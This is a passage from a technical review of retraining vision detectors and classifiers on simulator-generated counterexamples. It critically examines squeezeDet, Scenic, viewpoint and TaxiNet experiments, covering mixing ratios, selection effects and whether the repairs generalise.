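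Changing which images are in the training set had a more lasting effect than weighting the loss. When Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss didn't undo this. That favours rendering new scenes over weighting old ones, provided the new scenes are hard enough to move the decision boundary. Counterexamples are at least hard for the detector that failed on them, but generated images are often too easy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found generated trauma images easier to separate into classes than real ones, and suggests this is one reason adding them helped so little.

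### The failing images or fresh ones

Training on the counterexamples themselves is risky because the search also collects scenes that the simulator has labelled wrongly, such as those with boxes around completely hidden cars. Suppose the detector really fails on 1% of scenes and the simulator mislabels another 0.5%. A third of the counterexamples would then have wrong labels.

Generating new scenes from a description of the failure makes such mistakes a smaller share of the training data, because the engineer keeps every scene, including those the detector already handles. The description has to be right, though, and the previous section gave several reasons why it might not be.

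Dreossi and colleagues retrained squeezeDet with 250 images drawn from the patterns in their error tables, instead of the 750 counterexamples from uniform sampling. On a mixed test set of counterexamples, precision and recall were 0.766 and 0.881 with the 250 images, and 0.770 and 0.882 with the 750. They say the error tables let them reach similar accuracy with a third of the images.

But 250 ordinary counterexamples might have worked just as well. In the first round of the group's repeated retraining experiment, adding about 255 counterexamples from uniform sampling gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92 on new counterexamples, and adding 750 gave 0.80 and 0.91. The detector seems to have learned most of what it could from the first few hundred images, with or without error tables.

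### Starting over or continuing

The retrained detector can start from random parameters or from ones it has already learned. Starting over requires a full training run, but the old and new detectors are then trained the same way except for their data. Continuing takes less compute. Continuing on the targeted scenes alone is risky, because it sets $a$ to 100%. Ordinary scenes then have no weight in the loss, so nothing stops the detector from getting worse at them.

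Mixing old and new images avoids that. *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (Peng, 2025) fine-tunes a pretrained network on all the real training images together with the generated ones.

### One car detected as three

Fremont and colleagues followed one failure, the single car that squeezeDet detected as three, all the way to a retrained detector. They had trained squeezeDet on 4,000 GTA-V images, 1,000 each with one, two, three and four cars. To find the cause, the group wrote nine Scenic programs that kept most of the scene fixed and let some features vary. They rendered 150 images from each and ran the detector on them:

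| What varied | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Car model and colour | 80.3 | 100 |
| 2. Background | 50.5 | 99.3 |
| 3. Position and orientation, slightly | 62.8 | 100 |
| 4. Position, but staying close to the camera | 53.1 | 99.3 |
| 5. Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9 | 98.6 |
| 6. Position and angle | 67.5 | 100 |
| 7. Background, car model and colour | 61.3 | 100 |
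| 8. Position, staying close, with the same apparent angle | 52.4 | 100 |
| 9. Car model, staying close | 58.6 | 100 |

The detector almost always found the car, so its errors were mostly extra boxes. If varying a feature raises precision, the feature's original value probably helped cause those extra boxes. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, close to the detector's 83.1% on ordinary scenes. Changing only the background left precision at 50.5%, so the background had little effect.

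Letting the angle vary raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5% (variants 5 and 6), so the angle contributed to the failures. Keeping the car close lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4% (variants 5 and 8), so closeness contributed too. The group also concluded that the car model matters little when the car is close, because varying the model of a close car raised precision only from 53.1% to 58.6% (variants 4 and 9).

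That last conclusion is weakly supported. The group takes a 6.5-point difference as confirmation that closeness matters, but a 5.5-point difference as a sign that the car model doesn't matter much. With 150 images per variant, the two differences are too similar to support opposite conclusions. If precision varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for images with one car, each difference has a standard error of about 3 points.

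To generate images for retraining, the group let the car model vary, partly to avoid overfitting. They wrote one program for single cars close to the camera and a narrower one that also required a shallow viewing angle. Each program supplied 400 images to replace 400 of the one-car images, or 10% of the training set. For a baseline, they made copies of the failing image, cropping 10–20% from each side, flipping it horizontally half the time and blurring it by varying amounts.

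Replacing only one-car images kept the distribution of cars per image unchanged. If the group had replaced 400 images at random, the share of one-car images would have risen from 25% to 32.5%, and the detector might have predicted fewer boxes just because it had trained on images with fewer cars.

They then tested the retrained detectors on 400 ordinary scenes with one to four cars:

| Replacement for 400 one-car images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
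| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Close cars | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

The close cars raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by 1.1. If the test set contains about 1,000 cars, that means roughly 60 fewer false boxes and 11 more missed cars. Whether that is a good trade depends on the application, since a false box might make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, while a missed car might mean that it doesn't brake when it should.

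Fremont and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains the two weaker results, since the altered copies all show one car in one place and the shallow-angle images cover only a small range of angles. This is plausible for the copies, which lowered precision by 4.2 points, but less certain for the shallow-angle images. The group reports only one figure for each detector, and in their separate experiment with overlapping cars, precision on ordinary images had a spread of 2.3 to 3.7 points over eight training runs. The two close-car programs differ by 3.4 points, so another run might reverse their order. The loss of recall could also be due to chance.

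### How broad should the new scenes be?

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Fremont and colleagues arrange scenarios from specific to general: a concrete example, such as a car at an exact position; the same example with some noise; a structured scenario, such as "a badly-parked car"; and any car on the road. An engineer can start from a failing scene and make it more general, or start from a general program and add restrictions.

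The repair experiment can be read as a test of four points on this scale, each with 400 images. Altered copies of one image gave a precision of 78.7%, close cars at a shallow angle 84.0%, and close cars at any angle 87.4%. The broadest option, leaving the original one-car images in place, gave 82.9%. Precision was highest at an intermediate breadth, with scenes that share one cause of the failure and vary in everything else.

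A narrow program produces more failures per image but fewer kinds of failure. For example, the refined traffic-island program by Kim and colleagues produces two and a half times as many failures per image as the original, but all with the same car model at close range.

A sensible way to choose a program is to retrain the detector on its scenes, then test it on scenes from the next, more general level. A detector retrained on close cars at a shallow angle should also improve on close cars at other angles. If it improves only at the shallow angle, the program was too narrow.

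### Steering image generators towards hard images

Recent work applies the same idea to neural image generators, which can adjust their images directly to a model's weaknesses. Peng trains a generator that paints damage onto photographs of intact roads, together with the detector that has to find it. An extra term in the generator's loss rewards it when the detector does badly:

$$\mathcal{L}_h = -\mathcal{L}_{df} - \mathcal{L}_{dr}$$

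Here $\mathcal{L}_{df}$ is the detector's loss on generated images and $\mathcal{L}_{dr}$ is its loss on real ones. Only $\mathcal{L}_{df}$ can affect the generator's training, because real images don't depend on the generator. Other terms penalize unrealistic images, since otherwise the generator could raise the detector's loss by producing damage that nobody could recognize.

The steering added little. Without generated images, the detector had an F1 score of 61.47% on a benchmark covering six countries. Images from an ordinary generator raised it to 62.52%, adding a term for realism raised it to 62.94%, and adding the term for hard images raised it to 63.13%. The last step accounts for 0.19 of the 1.66 points gained. Peng doesn't state a mixing ratio.

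Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, let the progress of training decide when to add images. They train an image classifier entirely on generated pictures and steer the generator towards pictures that the classifier is unsure about. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_y p_y \ln p_y$. A picture that the classifier rates as 50% one class and 50% another scores 0.69, and one that it rates 99% to 1% scores 0.06. The procedure is:

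1. Generate an initial set of ordinary pictures and start training.
2. Check accuracy on real validation images at regular intervals.
3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, generate a new batch with steering and add it to the training set.
4. Continue training on old and new pictures together, and go back to step 2.

In one run on 100 classes, the first set and each new batch had 130,000 pictures, so steered pictures made up half the data after one batch was added and two thirds after two. With this method, 400,000 pictures gave the same accuracy as 3 million unsteered ones.

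When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues added a single batch, the classifier's accuracy rose with the strength of the steering up to a point and then fell. The same happened when they picked the most uncertain pictures from increasingly large pools. They suspect that the most extreme pictures are harmful outliers. A search that keeps only the worst scenes, as cross-entropy sampling tends to, could have the same problem.

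The best ratio of generated to real images differs between experiments. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), detectors generally got worse once generated images exceeded 25–50% of the training set. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) found that a branch-counting network had the lowest error when trained on seven synthetic images for every real one, or 87.5% synthetic images. The error was lower than with real images alone at most ratios up to about 22 to one, and higher beyond that.

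Adding generated images can also interfere with loss weights. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) starts with about 50 real images of a rare class, adds between half and 20 times as many generated ones, and weights the class by the inverse of its frequency. If that frequency includes the generated images, the total weight of the class stays the same no matter how many are added. When there are 20 times as many generated images as real ones, the real images account for less than 5% of that weight.

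The most direct test of targeting for detectors comes from Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*. They took 200 real images from each of six datasets and added 50, 100 or 200 copies in which a generator had redrawn one object. One strategy favoured classes that the detector found hard, with the weight

$$W_c = 0.5\,(1 - AP_c) + 0.5\,C_c$$

where $AP_c$ is the detector's AP on class $c$ and $C_c$ is how often it confuses the class with others. A class with an AP of 0.3 and a confusion rate of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.45. The strategy multiplied this by a score for object sizes, shapes and positions that were rare in the data.

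Choosing the objects at random raised mAP by 2.9 points on average, while the detector-weighted strategy raised it by 1.0. This isn't strong evidence against targeting, because results varied widely between training runs and because a weak class is a much vaguer target than a failing scene, since a detector can do well on cars in general and still fail on close ones.

The best number of added images also differed between datasets. It was 50 for three, 100 for one and 200 for another, but every amount reduced accuracy on the road traffic dataset. Félix and colleagues therefore used validation images to choose the amount for each dataset, with a strategy based only on gaps in the data. On the test images, the chosen amounts improved accuracy in four datasets and reduced it in two.

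## Does retraining fix the kind of scene that failed?

Retraining makes a detector better at the kind of scene it failed on, but usually not as good as it is on ordinary scenes. In the Berkeley experiments, retraining closed about half of that gap. The detector had already trained on every car model in those tests. Two experiments tested objects that were missing from the training scenes, but they used image classifiers instead of detectors, and their results were very different.

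### How much each method's counterexamples helped

Dreossi and colleagues retrained squeezeDet separately with 750 counterexamples from each of four search methods, then tested every retrained detector on new counterexamples from each method and on a mixture of all four. For comparison, they trained another detector with ordinary augmentation, which meant cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original images. The gains in this table are in percentage points, averaged over the five test sets and five runs of the experiment.

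| Training data | Gain in precision | Gain in recall | Precision / recall on cross-entropy counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original images only | – | – | 0.37 / 0.49 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 | 0.39 / 0.51 |
| Plus uniform counterexamples | 14.43 | 14.56 | 0.59 / 0.72 |
| Plus Halton counterexamples | 16.05 | 14.57 | 0.56 / 0.67 |
| Plus cross-entropy counterexamples | 16.11 | 6.18 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
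| Plus uniform counterexamples at least 0.5 apart | 14.95 | 14.26 | 0.61 / 0.72 |

Counterexamples helped about three times as much as ordinary augmentation, except for recall after cross-entropy sampling. The group concludes that Halton sampling did best overall because its scenes are more varied. But the paper's recall gain for Halton sampling looks wrong. The recalls it lists for each test set average to a gain of 13.3 points, less than for either kind of uniform sampling. All the other averages agree with the listed numbers. The paper also gives no spread over the five runs, so differences of one or two points can't support a ranking.

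Cross-entropy sampling has a clearer weakness. On the other methods' test sets, the detector retrained on its counterexamples gained 12 to 16 points of precision but only 2 to 4 points of recall. It reported fewer false boxes but still missed most of the cars it had missed before. A likely reason is that the counterexamples resemble one another and so cover only a few kinds of mistake.

None of the repairs was complete. On the cross-entropy counterexamples, precision rose from 0.37 to 0.61 at best, while the original detector had a precision of 0.98 on ordinary scenes. The share of the gap that retraining closed is

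$$\frac{0.614 - 0.372}{0.985 - 0.372} = 0.39$$

For the other three methods, the share was 40% to 52% when the training and test counterexamples came from the same method. For recall, it ranged from 43% to 84% across all four methods. After retraining on uniform counterexamples, mean precision on new uniform counterexamples was 0.76, so many of those scenes probably still counted as failures.

Retraining on the 250 error-table scenes matched retraining on 750 uniform counterexamples on the mixed test set. Results were also similar on the uniform, Halton and distance-constrained test sets, with precision within 1.5 points and recall within about 3. But the group reports no result for these 250 scenes on the cross-entropy counterexamples, which are the hardest. The mixed test set can't show how they would do there, because it seems to contain few cross-entropy counterexamples. If the four methods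 had contributed equally to it, the original detector's precision on it should have been about 0.59, but it was 0.64.

### Testing on one detector's mistakes

The test sets contain only images that the original detector got wrong, which gives any other detector an advantage. Two detectors trained on the same images from different random starting values make somewhat different mistakes. If the second is tested only on the first one's mistakes, it will get some of the images right even if it is no better overall.

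This selection effect could in principle explain the entire gain in precision. Suppose someone trains a second detector on the same 1,500 images, and it fails on only 60% of the first detector's uniform counterexamples. If its precision is 0.617 on those and 0.985 on the rest, its precision on the whole set is

$$0.6 \times 0.617 + 0.4 \times 0.985 = 0.764$$

The detector that Dreossi and colleagues retrained on 750 uniform counterexamples had a precision of 0.763. They didn't test a second detector trained only on the original images, so the real size of the effect is unknown.

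The effect can be large in other fields. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they gave the same model another 128 attempts at each without further training, it solved 7 of the 25 at least once. If they had trained the model in between, they might have credited the training with those 7 problems.

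A detector normally returns the same boxes every time it runs on an image, so the luck comes from the training run instead. A similar remedy is to train a control detector on the original data and give it the same test. One control may not be enough. Over 110 comparisons of the unchanged language model with itself, the share of newly solved problems averaged 17.6%, compared with 28% in that first comparison.

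For squeezeDet, the best clue is that retraining with ordinary augmentation, using images not chosen to address the failures, still raised precision on the counterexamples by 4.9 points. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of augmentation and the rest a selection effect. If augmentation did no harm, the selection effect was at most about 5 points, so roughly 10 of the 14 to 16 points gained can be attributed to the added counterexamples.

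On the cross-entropy counterexamples, ordinary augmentation raised precision by 1.9 points, while the best set of counterexamples raised it by 24.2. Luck seems to matter less for severe failures. The comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper that retraining repaired something, but it assumes that augmentation does no harm. In the experiment by Fremont and colleagues with altered copies of one failing image, augmentation lowered precision.

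Research on language tests also suggests that most failures are shared between models but some are not. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four tests, removed the questions that were easy for one chosen model, and tested 18 models on the rest. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of one test, in which they judge whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

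The questions left after filtering were hard for all the models, but a model did much worse when it came from the same pretrained network as the model used for filtering, even though Phang and colleagues had fine-tuned the two separately. If detectors behave the same way, one that restarts from the same pretrained parameters as its predecessor will keep more of its predecessor's mistakes than one that starts from different parameters, and the selection effect will be smaller.

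They also found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of questions that human annotators disagreed on. A test set of counterexamples can likewise contain a disproportionate number of the simulator's labelling mistakes, and a detector that learns to reproduce those mistakes would score higher without detecting objects more accurately.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) provides some direct evidence of failures shared between vision models. The researchers rendered 3D objects in random positions and orientations and, for each object, collected 1,350 images that the image classifier Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. The detector YOLOv3, which had been trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of these images for the 13 objects tested. It failed on only 19% of the images that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly.

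Those failures were very common, since Inception-v3 typically recognized an object in only 3% of random poses. SqueezeDet failed on about 1% of the random scenes from the Berkeley generator. Chance differences between training runs could matter much more for failures that rare.

### The missing batch of ordinary scenes

Even if the selection effect is small, counterexamples may not be better than other new images. Dreossi and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is to retrain a detector with 750 new random scenes. At a failure rate of 1%, only about eight of those scenes would be counterexamples, so comparing the two retrained detectors would show fairly well how much the failures themselves contribute.

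*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) does include this kind of comparison, for image classifiers that fail when they see an object from an unusual angle. The experiment used 1,000 3D objects, ten from each of 100 classes. Nine objects per class were for training and one was for testing. Training went as follows:

1. For each training object, search for a distribution $p$ of camera viewpoints $v$ from which the classifier does badly.
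2. Draw viewpoints from that distribution and render the object from them.
3. Train the classifier on these renderings together with ordinary photographs, in a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Update the distribution for one object in each class, and repeat for 60 passes.

The search maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\mathcal{L}(v)\right] + \lambda H(p)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(v)$ is the classifier's loss on the rendering from viewpoint $v$, $H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the viewpoints are more varied, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a single bad angle.

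The two control groups used renderings of the same training objects, from random viewpoints or from the angles most common in photographs. The table gives the accuracy on difficult viewpoints for two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B/16:

| Renderings added to training | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Common viewpoints | 19.3 | 46.5 |
| Random viewpoints | 33.5 | 67.3 |
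| Viewpoints found by the search | 59.6 | 83.1 |

Searching for failures clearly helped, but training on random viewpoints alone produced 48% of the full gain for ResNet-50 and 71% for ViT-B/16. Without this comparison, a reader would credit the search with two to three times its actual contribution.

More random scenes would probably have added little in the Berkeley experiment, because SqueezeDet had already trained on 1,500 of them from the same generator and did very well on them. The two classifiers had trained only on photographs, so they could learn more from any rendering from a new angle. Only an experiment could show how much more random scenes would have helped SqueezeDet.

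*SafeFix* (2025), which repairs image classifiers with generated images, includes an untargeted baseline that adds synthetic images of each class without aiming at the attributes behind the failures. It also measures failure rates on groups of images that share a rare attribute. This avoids the selection effect because the test images are chosen by their content.

### Overlapping cars

Fremont and colleagues tried to improve squeezeDet's detection of overlapping cars. They wrote a short Scenic program that places one car in view and a second 4 to 10 metres behind it, shifted 1.25 to 2.75 metres to the left or right so that it is still partly visible. They generated 250 of these scenes for training and 200 for testing, and kept them whether or not the detector failed.

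The original training data consisted of 5,000 images from Driving in the Matrix, a public dataset of screenshots from GTA-V. The game's own driving AI had driven around at random while a program took the pictures. The group replaced a random 5% of these images with the 250 overlap scenes and retrained the detector. They ran each version eight times, with different random selections of game images:

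| Test images | Measure | Game images only | With 5% overlap scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping cars | Precision (%) | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlapping cars | Recall (%) | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Overlapping cars | AP (%) | 61.7 ± 2.2 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |
| Ordinary game images | Precision (%) | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary game images | Recall (%) | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
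| Ordinary game images | AP (%) | 36.1 ± 1.1 | 36.0 ± 1.0 |

If the spreads are standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over the eight runs, the standard error of a difference between two means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{8}}$$

AP on overlapping cars rose by 4.1 points, more than four times the standard error of 0.9. Precision rose by 6.1 points, or two and a half standard errors. Recall rose by 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.6, so that gain could easily be chance. Accuracy on ordinary game images didn't change. The standard errors don't account for the choice of overlap scenes, because all eight runs used the same 250 for training and the same 200 for testing.

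Retraining must have improved precision on overlapping cars mostly by removing superfluous boxes. This doesn't fit very well with Fremont and colleagues' suggestion that the original detector had low precision because it placed boxes badly. The 200 test images contain 400 cars, so the change in recall means the retrained detector found about 6 more cars. If precision is computed over all the images together, it also produced about 35 fewer false boxes. A badly placed box counts as false and also leaves its car without a match, so correcting 35 of them would have added 35 found cars.

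The detector may also have improved partly because it had seen other Scenic scenes, regardless of the overlap. Like the test scenes, and unlike the game images, each overlap scene contains exactly two cars, drawn from 13 models and placed by a Scenic program. Replacing 250 game images with ordinary two-car Scenic scenes would have tested this explanation.

### Mixtures of two-car scenes

A second experiment in the paper's appendix removes most of that problem by taking all the images from Scenic programs. Fremont and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes with two cars in any position and 1,000 overlap scenes. They trained squeezeDet on mixtures of the two sets, keeping the total number of images fixed. The first set also includes some overlapping cars, but with much less overlap on average.

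The group trained eight detectors on each mixture and tested them on 400 new scenes of each kind. For each detector, they recorded the highest precision and recall at any of five points near the end of training. This slightly inflates all the figures but treats the mixtures equally.

| Share of overlap scenes in training | Precision on overlaps (%) | Recall on overlaps (%) | Precision on ordinary two-car scenes (%) | Recall on ordinary two-car scenes (%) |
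| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 |
| 10% | 93.9 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 | 95.3 ± 2.1 | 96.2 ± 0.5 |
| 20% | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.4 | 96.5 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
| 30% | 96.0 ± 1.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 | 96.5 ± 0.9 | 96.5 ± 0.6 |

The overlap results are the clearest evidence in the Berkeley papers that training on targeted scenes can fix the kind of failure they target. Of the 800 cars in the 400 overlap scenes, the detector missed about 143 when trained without overlap scenes, then 105, 82 and 79 as their share of the training data rose. The first two drops are well outside the random variation between runs, but the last, from a 20% share to 30%, is not. Adding more overlap scenes had almost stopped helping by then, although the detector still missed about 10% of the cars in overlap scenes, compared with 3.5% in ordinary two-car scenes.

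Retraining fixed different mistakes in the two experiments. Recall rose in the two-car experiment and precision rose in the experiment with game images, while the other measure hardly changed in each case. The overlap scenes came from the same Scenic program both times. The mistakes a detector makes when one car partly hides another therefore depend on what else it has trained on, so retraining on the same scenes may affect another detector differently.

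Across the two experiments, general similarity between the training and test scenes probably mattered more than the targeted images did. A detector trained on 1,000 ordinary two-car scenes from the same source as the test images, with no specially generated overlaps, had 94.6% precision and 82.1% recall on overlapping cars. The detector trained on 4,750 game images and 250 overlap scenes had 68.9% precision and 67.3% recall. The experiments used different test images and different rules for choosing a trained network, but the gaps are large, at 26 and 15 points.

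Fremont and colleagues' other repair was meant to stop squeezeDet from detecting a single car as three. They tested it only on ordinary scenes, so we don't know how often the retrained detector still detects one close car as several.

### Objects missing from the training scenes

In all these detector experiments, the test scenes contained the same cars as the training scenes. The generator by Dreossi and colleagues has only 36 car pictures. If scenes with one, two and three cars are equally common, each picture appears about 83 times in the original training set. The white Porsche, among the most frequent cars in the failing scenes, is the same picture every time, only scaled and recoloured. A detector could learn to recognize that picture in difficult places and still miss a different white sports car.

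Alcorn and colleagues tested this directly on AlexNet, an image classifier. They used 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, each from a different class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each object, they added a new class to the ImageNet training images, made up of 1,300 renderings that another classifier, Inception-v3, had got wrong. They then tested the retrained AlexNet on a million random poses of each object, and on random poses of seven other objects from the same categories as seven of the original 30.

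| Median error (%) | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 training objects | 99.67 | 6.7 |
| 7 new objects | 99.81 | 89.2 |
| 30 training objects, high-confidence errors only | 87.8 | 1.9 |
| 7 new objects, high-confidence errors only | 48.2 | 33.3 |

Retraining fixed almost all of the failures on the training objects but almost none on new objects. The selection effect can't explain the improvement on the training objects, because the test poses were random and the original network failed on nearly all of them. If the test had used only new poses of the same 30 objects, retraining would have seemed very successful.

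Even the small improvement on new objects may have little to do with the network learning about shape. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that it used the plain grey background in all the renderings to tell the 30 new classes from the 1,000 classes of photographs. A network that had learned only this would be wrong 96.7% of the time if it guessed among the 30 classes at random. The actual error rate was 89.2%. The group also suggests that features unrelated to an object's geometry were enough to tell just 30 objects apart.

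The 2023 viewpoint experiment also tested on new objects, and its result was much better. ResNet-50's accuracy on their difficult viewpoints rose from 9.0% to 59.6%. One likely reason is that the classifier trained on nine objects per class instead of one, so memorizing a particular object was less useful. Alcorn and colleagues had predicted that many more objects might help, but they couldn't test this because good 3D models were expensive and no large public collection existed.

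The failures in the viewpoint experiment were also similar within a class. For example, four different sofas were hard to recognize from similar angles, so training on some sofas could help with others. As training went on, the viewpoints found by the search became less varied and the classifier began to overfit. To prevent this, the training method used the similarity within a class, sometimes rendering an object from viewpoints that the search had found for another object of the same class.

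But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the number of objects caused the different results. AlexNet is an older and weaker network than ResNet-50, and its renderings had their own classes instead of sharing a class with photographs. One experiment tested on random poses and the other on viewpoints chosen to be difficult. Training the same network on one, three and nine objects per class would isolate the effect of the number of objects.

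Neither experiment involved drawing boxes, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to detectors. A detector that looks only for cars doesn't have to tell a school bus from a fire engine, which may make new models easier to recognize. But it does have to separate a car from its background and from other cars, which the classifiers never had to do because each rendering contained only one object.

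Some robotics studies that train models on failures now test familiar and unfamiliar objects separately. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) does this for a world model, a network that generates video of the results of a robot's actions. The training data include simulated failures, such as a gripper closing at the wrong time. Of the 1,200 simulated test clips, 784 show objects from the training data and 416 show nine other objects. Researchers could easily make a similar split with the Scenic programs by leaving three of the 13 car models out of all the training scenes. They could then compare recall on overlapping cars for those three models and the other ten.

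## What happens when search and retraining are repeated?

Dreossi and colleagues ran three rounds of search and retraining on squeezeDet to learn whether the detector would overfit to the failing scenes, and whether the search would eventually find no more of them. Failing scenes became harder to find each round, but the search kept finding some, and the detector sometimes got worse again at scenes from earlier rounds.

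### Three rounds with squeezeDet

Each round went as follows:

1. Draw scenes uniformly at random and collect those on which the current detector fails.
2. Set half of these counterexamples aside for testing.
3. Train four detectors, adding 120, 255, 525 or 750 images from the other half to the training set. These amounts are 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the original 1,500 images.
4. Keep the detector with the highest precision and recall, and start the next round with it and its training set.

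Old counterexamples stay in the training set, so it keeps growing. The group kept the detector with 255 added images in the first round and the one with 750 in the second, so the third round started from 2,505 images. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over five experiments:

| Round and images added | Original test set | First-round failures | Second-round failures | Third-round failures |
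| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original detector | 0.985 / 0.984 | 0.70 / 0.80 | – | – |
| 1: 120 | 0.984 / 0.986 | 0.76 / 0.87 | – | – |
| 1: 255 (kept) | 0.988 / 0.991 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.84 | – |
| 1: 525 | 0.984 / 0.991 | 0.82 / 0.91 | – | – |
| 1: 750 | 0.987 / 0.991 | 0.80 / 0.91 | – | – |
| 2: 120 | 0.995 / 0.996 | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.86 | – |
| 2: 255 | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.86 | – |
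| 2: 525 | 0.993 / 0.996 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.88 | – |
| 2: 750 (kept) | 0.990 / 0.994 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.70 |
| 3: 120 | 0.989 / 0.997 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| 3: 255 (best) | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.95 |
| 3: 525 | 0.983 / 0.994 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.85 |
| 3: 750 | 0.991 / 0.996 | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.92 |

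The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. The group stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours.

Accuracy on ordinary synthetic scenes mostly improved. The group writes that it didn't decrease, which is true of recall, but three of the twelve retrained detectors had lower precision than the original 0.985, by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The failures that remained after each round were more severe, probably because retraining fixed the milder mistakes first. Precision on a detector's own counterexamples fell from 0.70 at the start to 0.59 after one round and 0.53 after two. A detector always scores badly on its own counterexamples, but the score doesn't have to fall with each round.

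### Did the detector forget?

The best first-round detector had a precision of 0.82 on the first-round failures. On the same images, the second-round detectors ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 and the third-round detectors from 0.71 to 0.84. Some later detectors therefore seem to have lost part of the improvement from the first round.

The first-round counterexamples stayed in the training set, so the usual cause of forgetting, leaving out old data, doesn't apply here. Their share of the set fell from 14.5% for the detector kept after the first round to 10.2% for the one kept after the second. If this dilution were the cause, the detectors trained with the most new images should have done worst on the old failures, but in the second round precision on those failures rose from 0.73 with 120 new images to 0.86 with 750. The second-round repairs held up, with average precision on the second-round failures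 at 0.76 across the four second-round detectors and 0.80 across the four third-round ones.

Chance differences between training runs fit the third-round results better. With 120, 255 and 525 new images, precision on the first-round failures was 0.71, 0.84 and 0.73, and on the third-round failures it was 0.76, 0.88 and 0.77. There is no obvious reason why 255 images should help so much more than 120 or 525. Choosing the best of four detectors each round also favours detectors that scored well by chance, which makes the next round look like a decline. Averaged over all four detectors, precision on the first-round failures was 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 in the three rounds, a small decline compared with the variation within each round.

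Noise doesn't seem to fully explain the scatter in the third round either. If each figure is an average over five independent training runs, single detectors would have to vary by about 13 points to produce that scatter. The largest spread in the eight-run experiment with overlapping cars and game images was 6 points. The paper gives no spread for its own figures.

Training runs can differ greatly in how easily a search finds inputs that the resulting network gets wrong, even when test accuracy is high. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, studied this with small networks that sort points, not images, into two classes. They took a network for which such errors were hard to find and retrained it, changing one source of randomness at a time. Then they searched near correctly classified points for ones that the retrained network got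 wrong. The search succeeded for 8% of the points it started from when the network was retrained on a new sample of data, and for 99% when it was retrained from new random initial parameters.

Training several detectors on the same images, from different starting values, would show how large the noise is for squeezeDet. Following individual scenes would also help. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) recommends rerunning every failed test after retraining and sorting the tests into repaired and unrepaired ones. If forgetting is the cause, most of the retrained detectors should start failing on the same scenes, whereas noise should make each fail on different ones.

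The squeezeDet experiment also lacks a comparison with new ordinary scenes. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, made one with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. Its network estimates the plane's position from a camera image, so it isn't a detector. The team had already trained a new version on varied simulated images, and it kept to the centreline as required in 82% of test runs. They then trained it further, with 20% more images of one of three kinds:

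| Extra images | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary scenes | 85% |
| Scenes from a distribution that the search had shifted towards failures | 82% |
| Scenes at a runway intersection, where the system did badly | 73% |

Here targeted images helped less than ordinary ones, and the intersection images clearly hurt performance. The team had more success starting over with a training set that over-represented the intersection and the start of the runway. That version succeeded in 86% of runs but did worse than earlier versions on the rest of the runway. The team reports a single figure for each variant and completed only one full round of searching, diagnosing and retraining.

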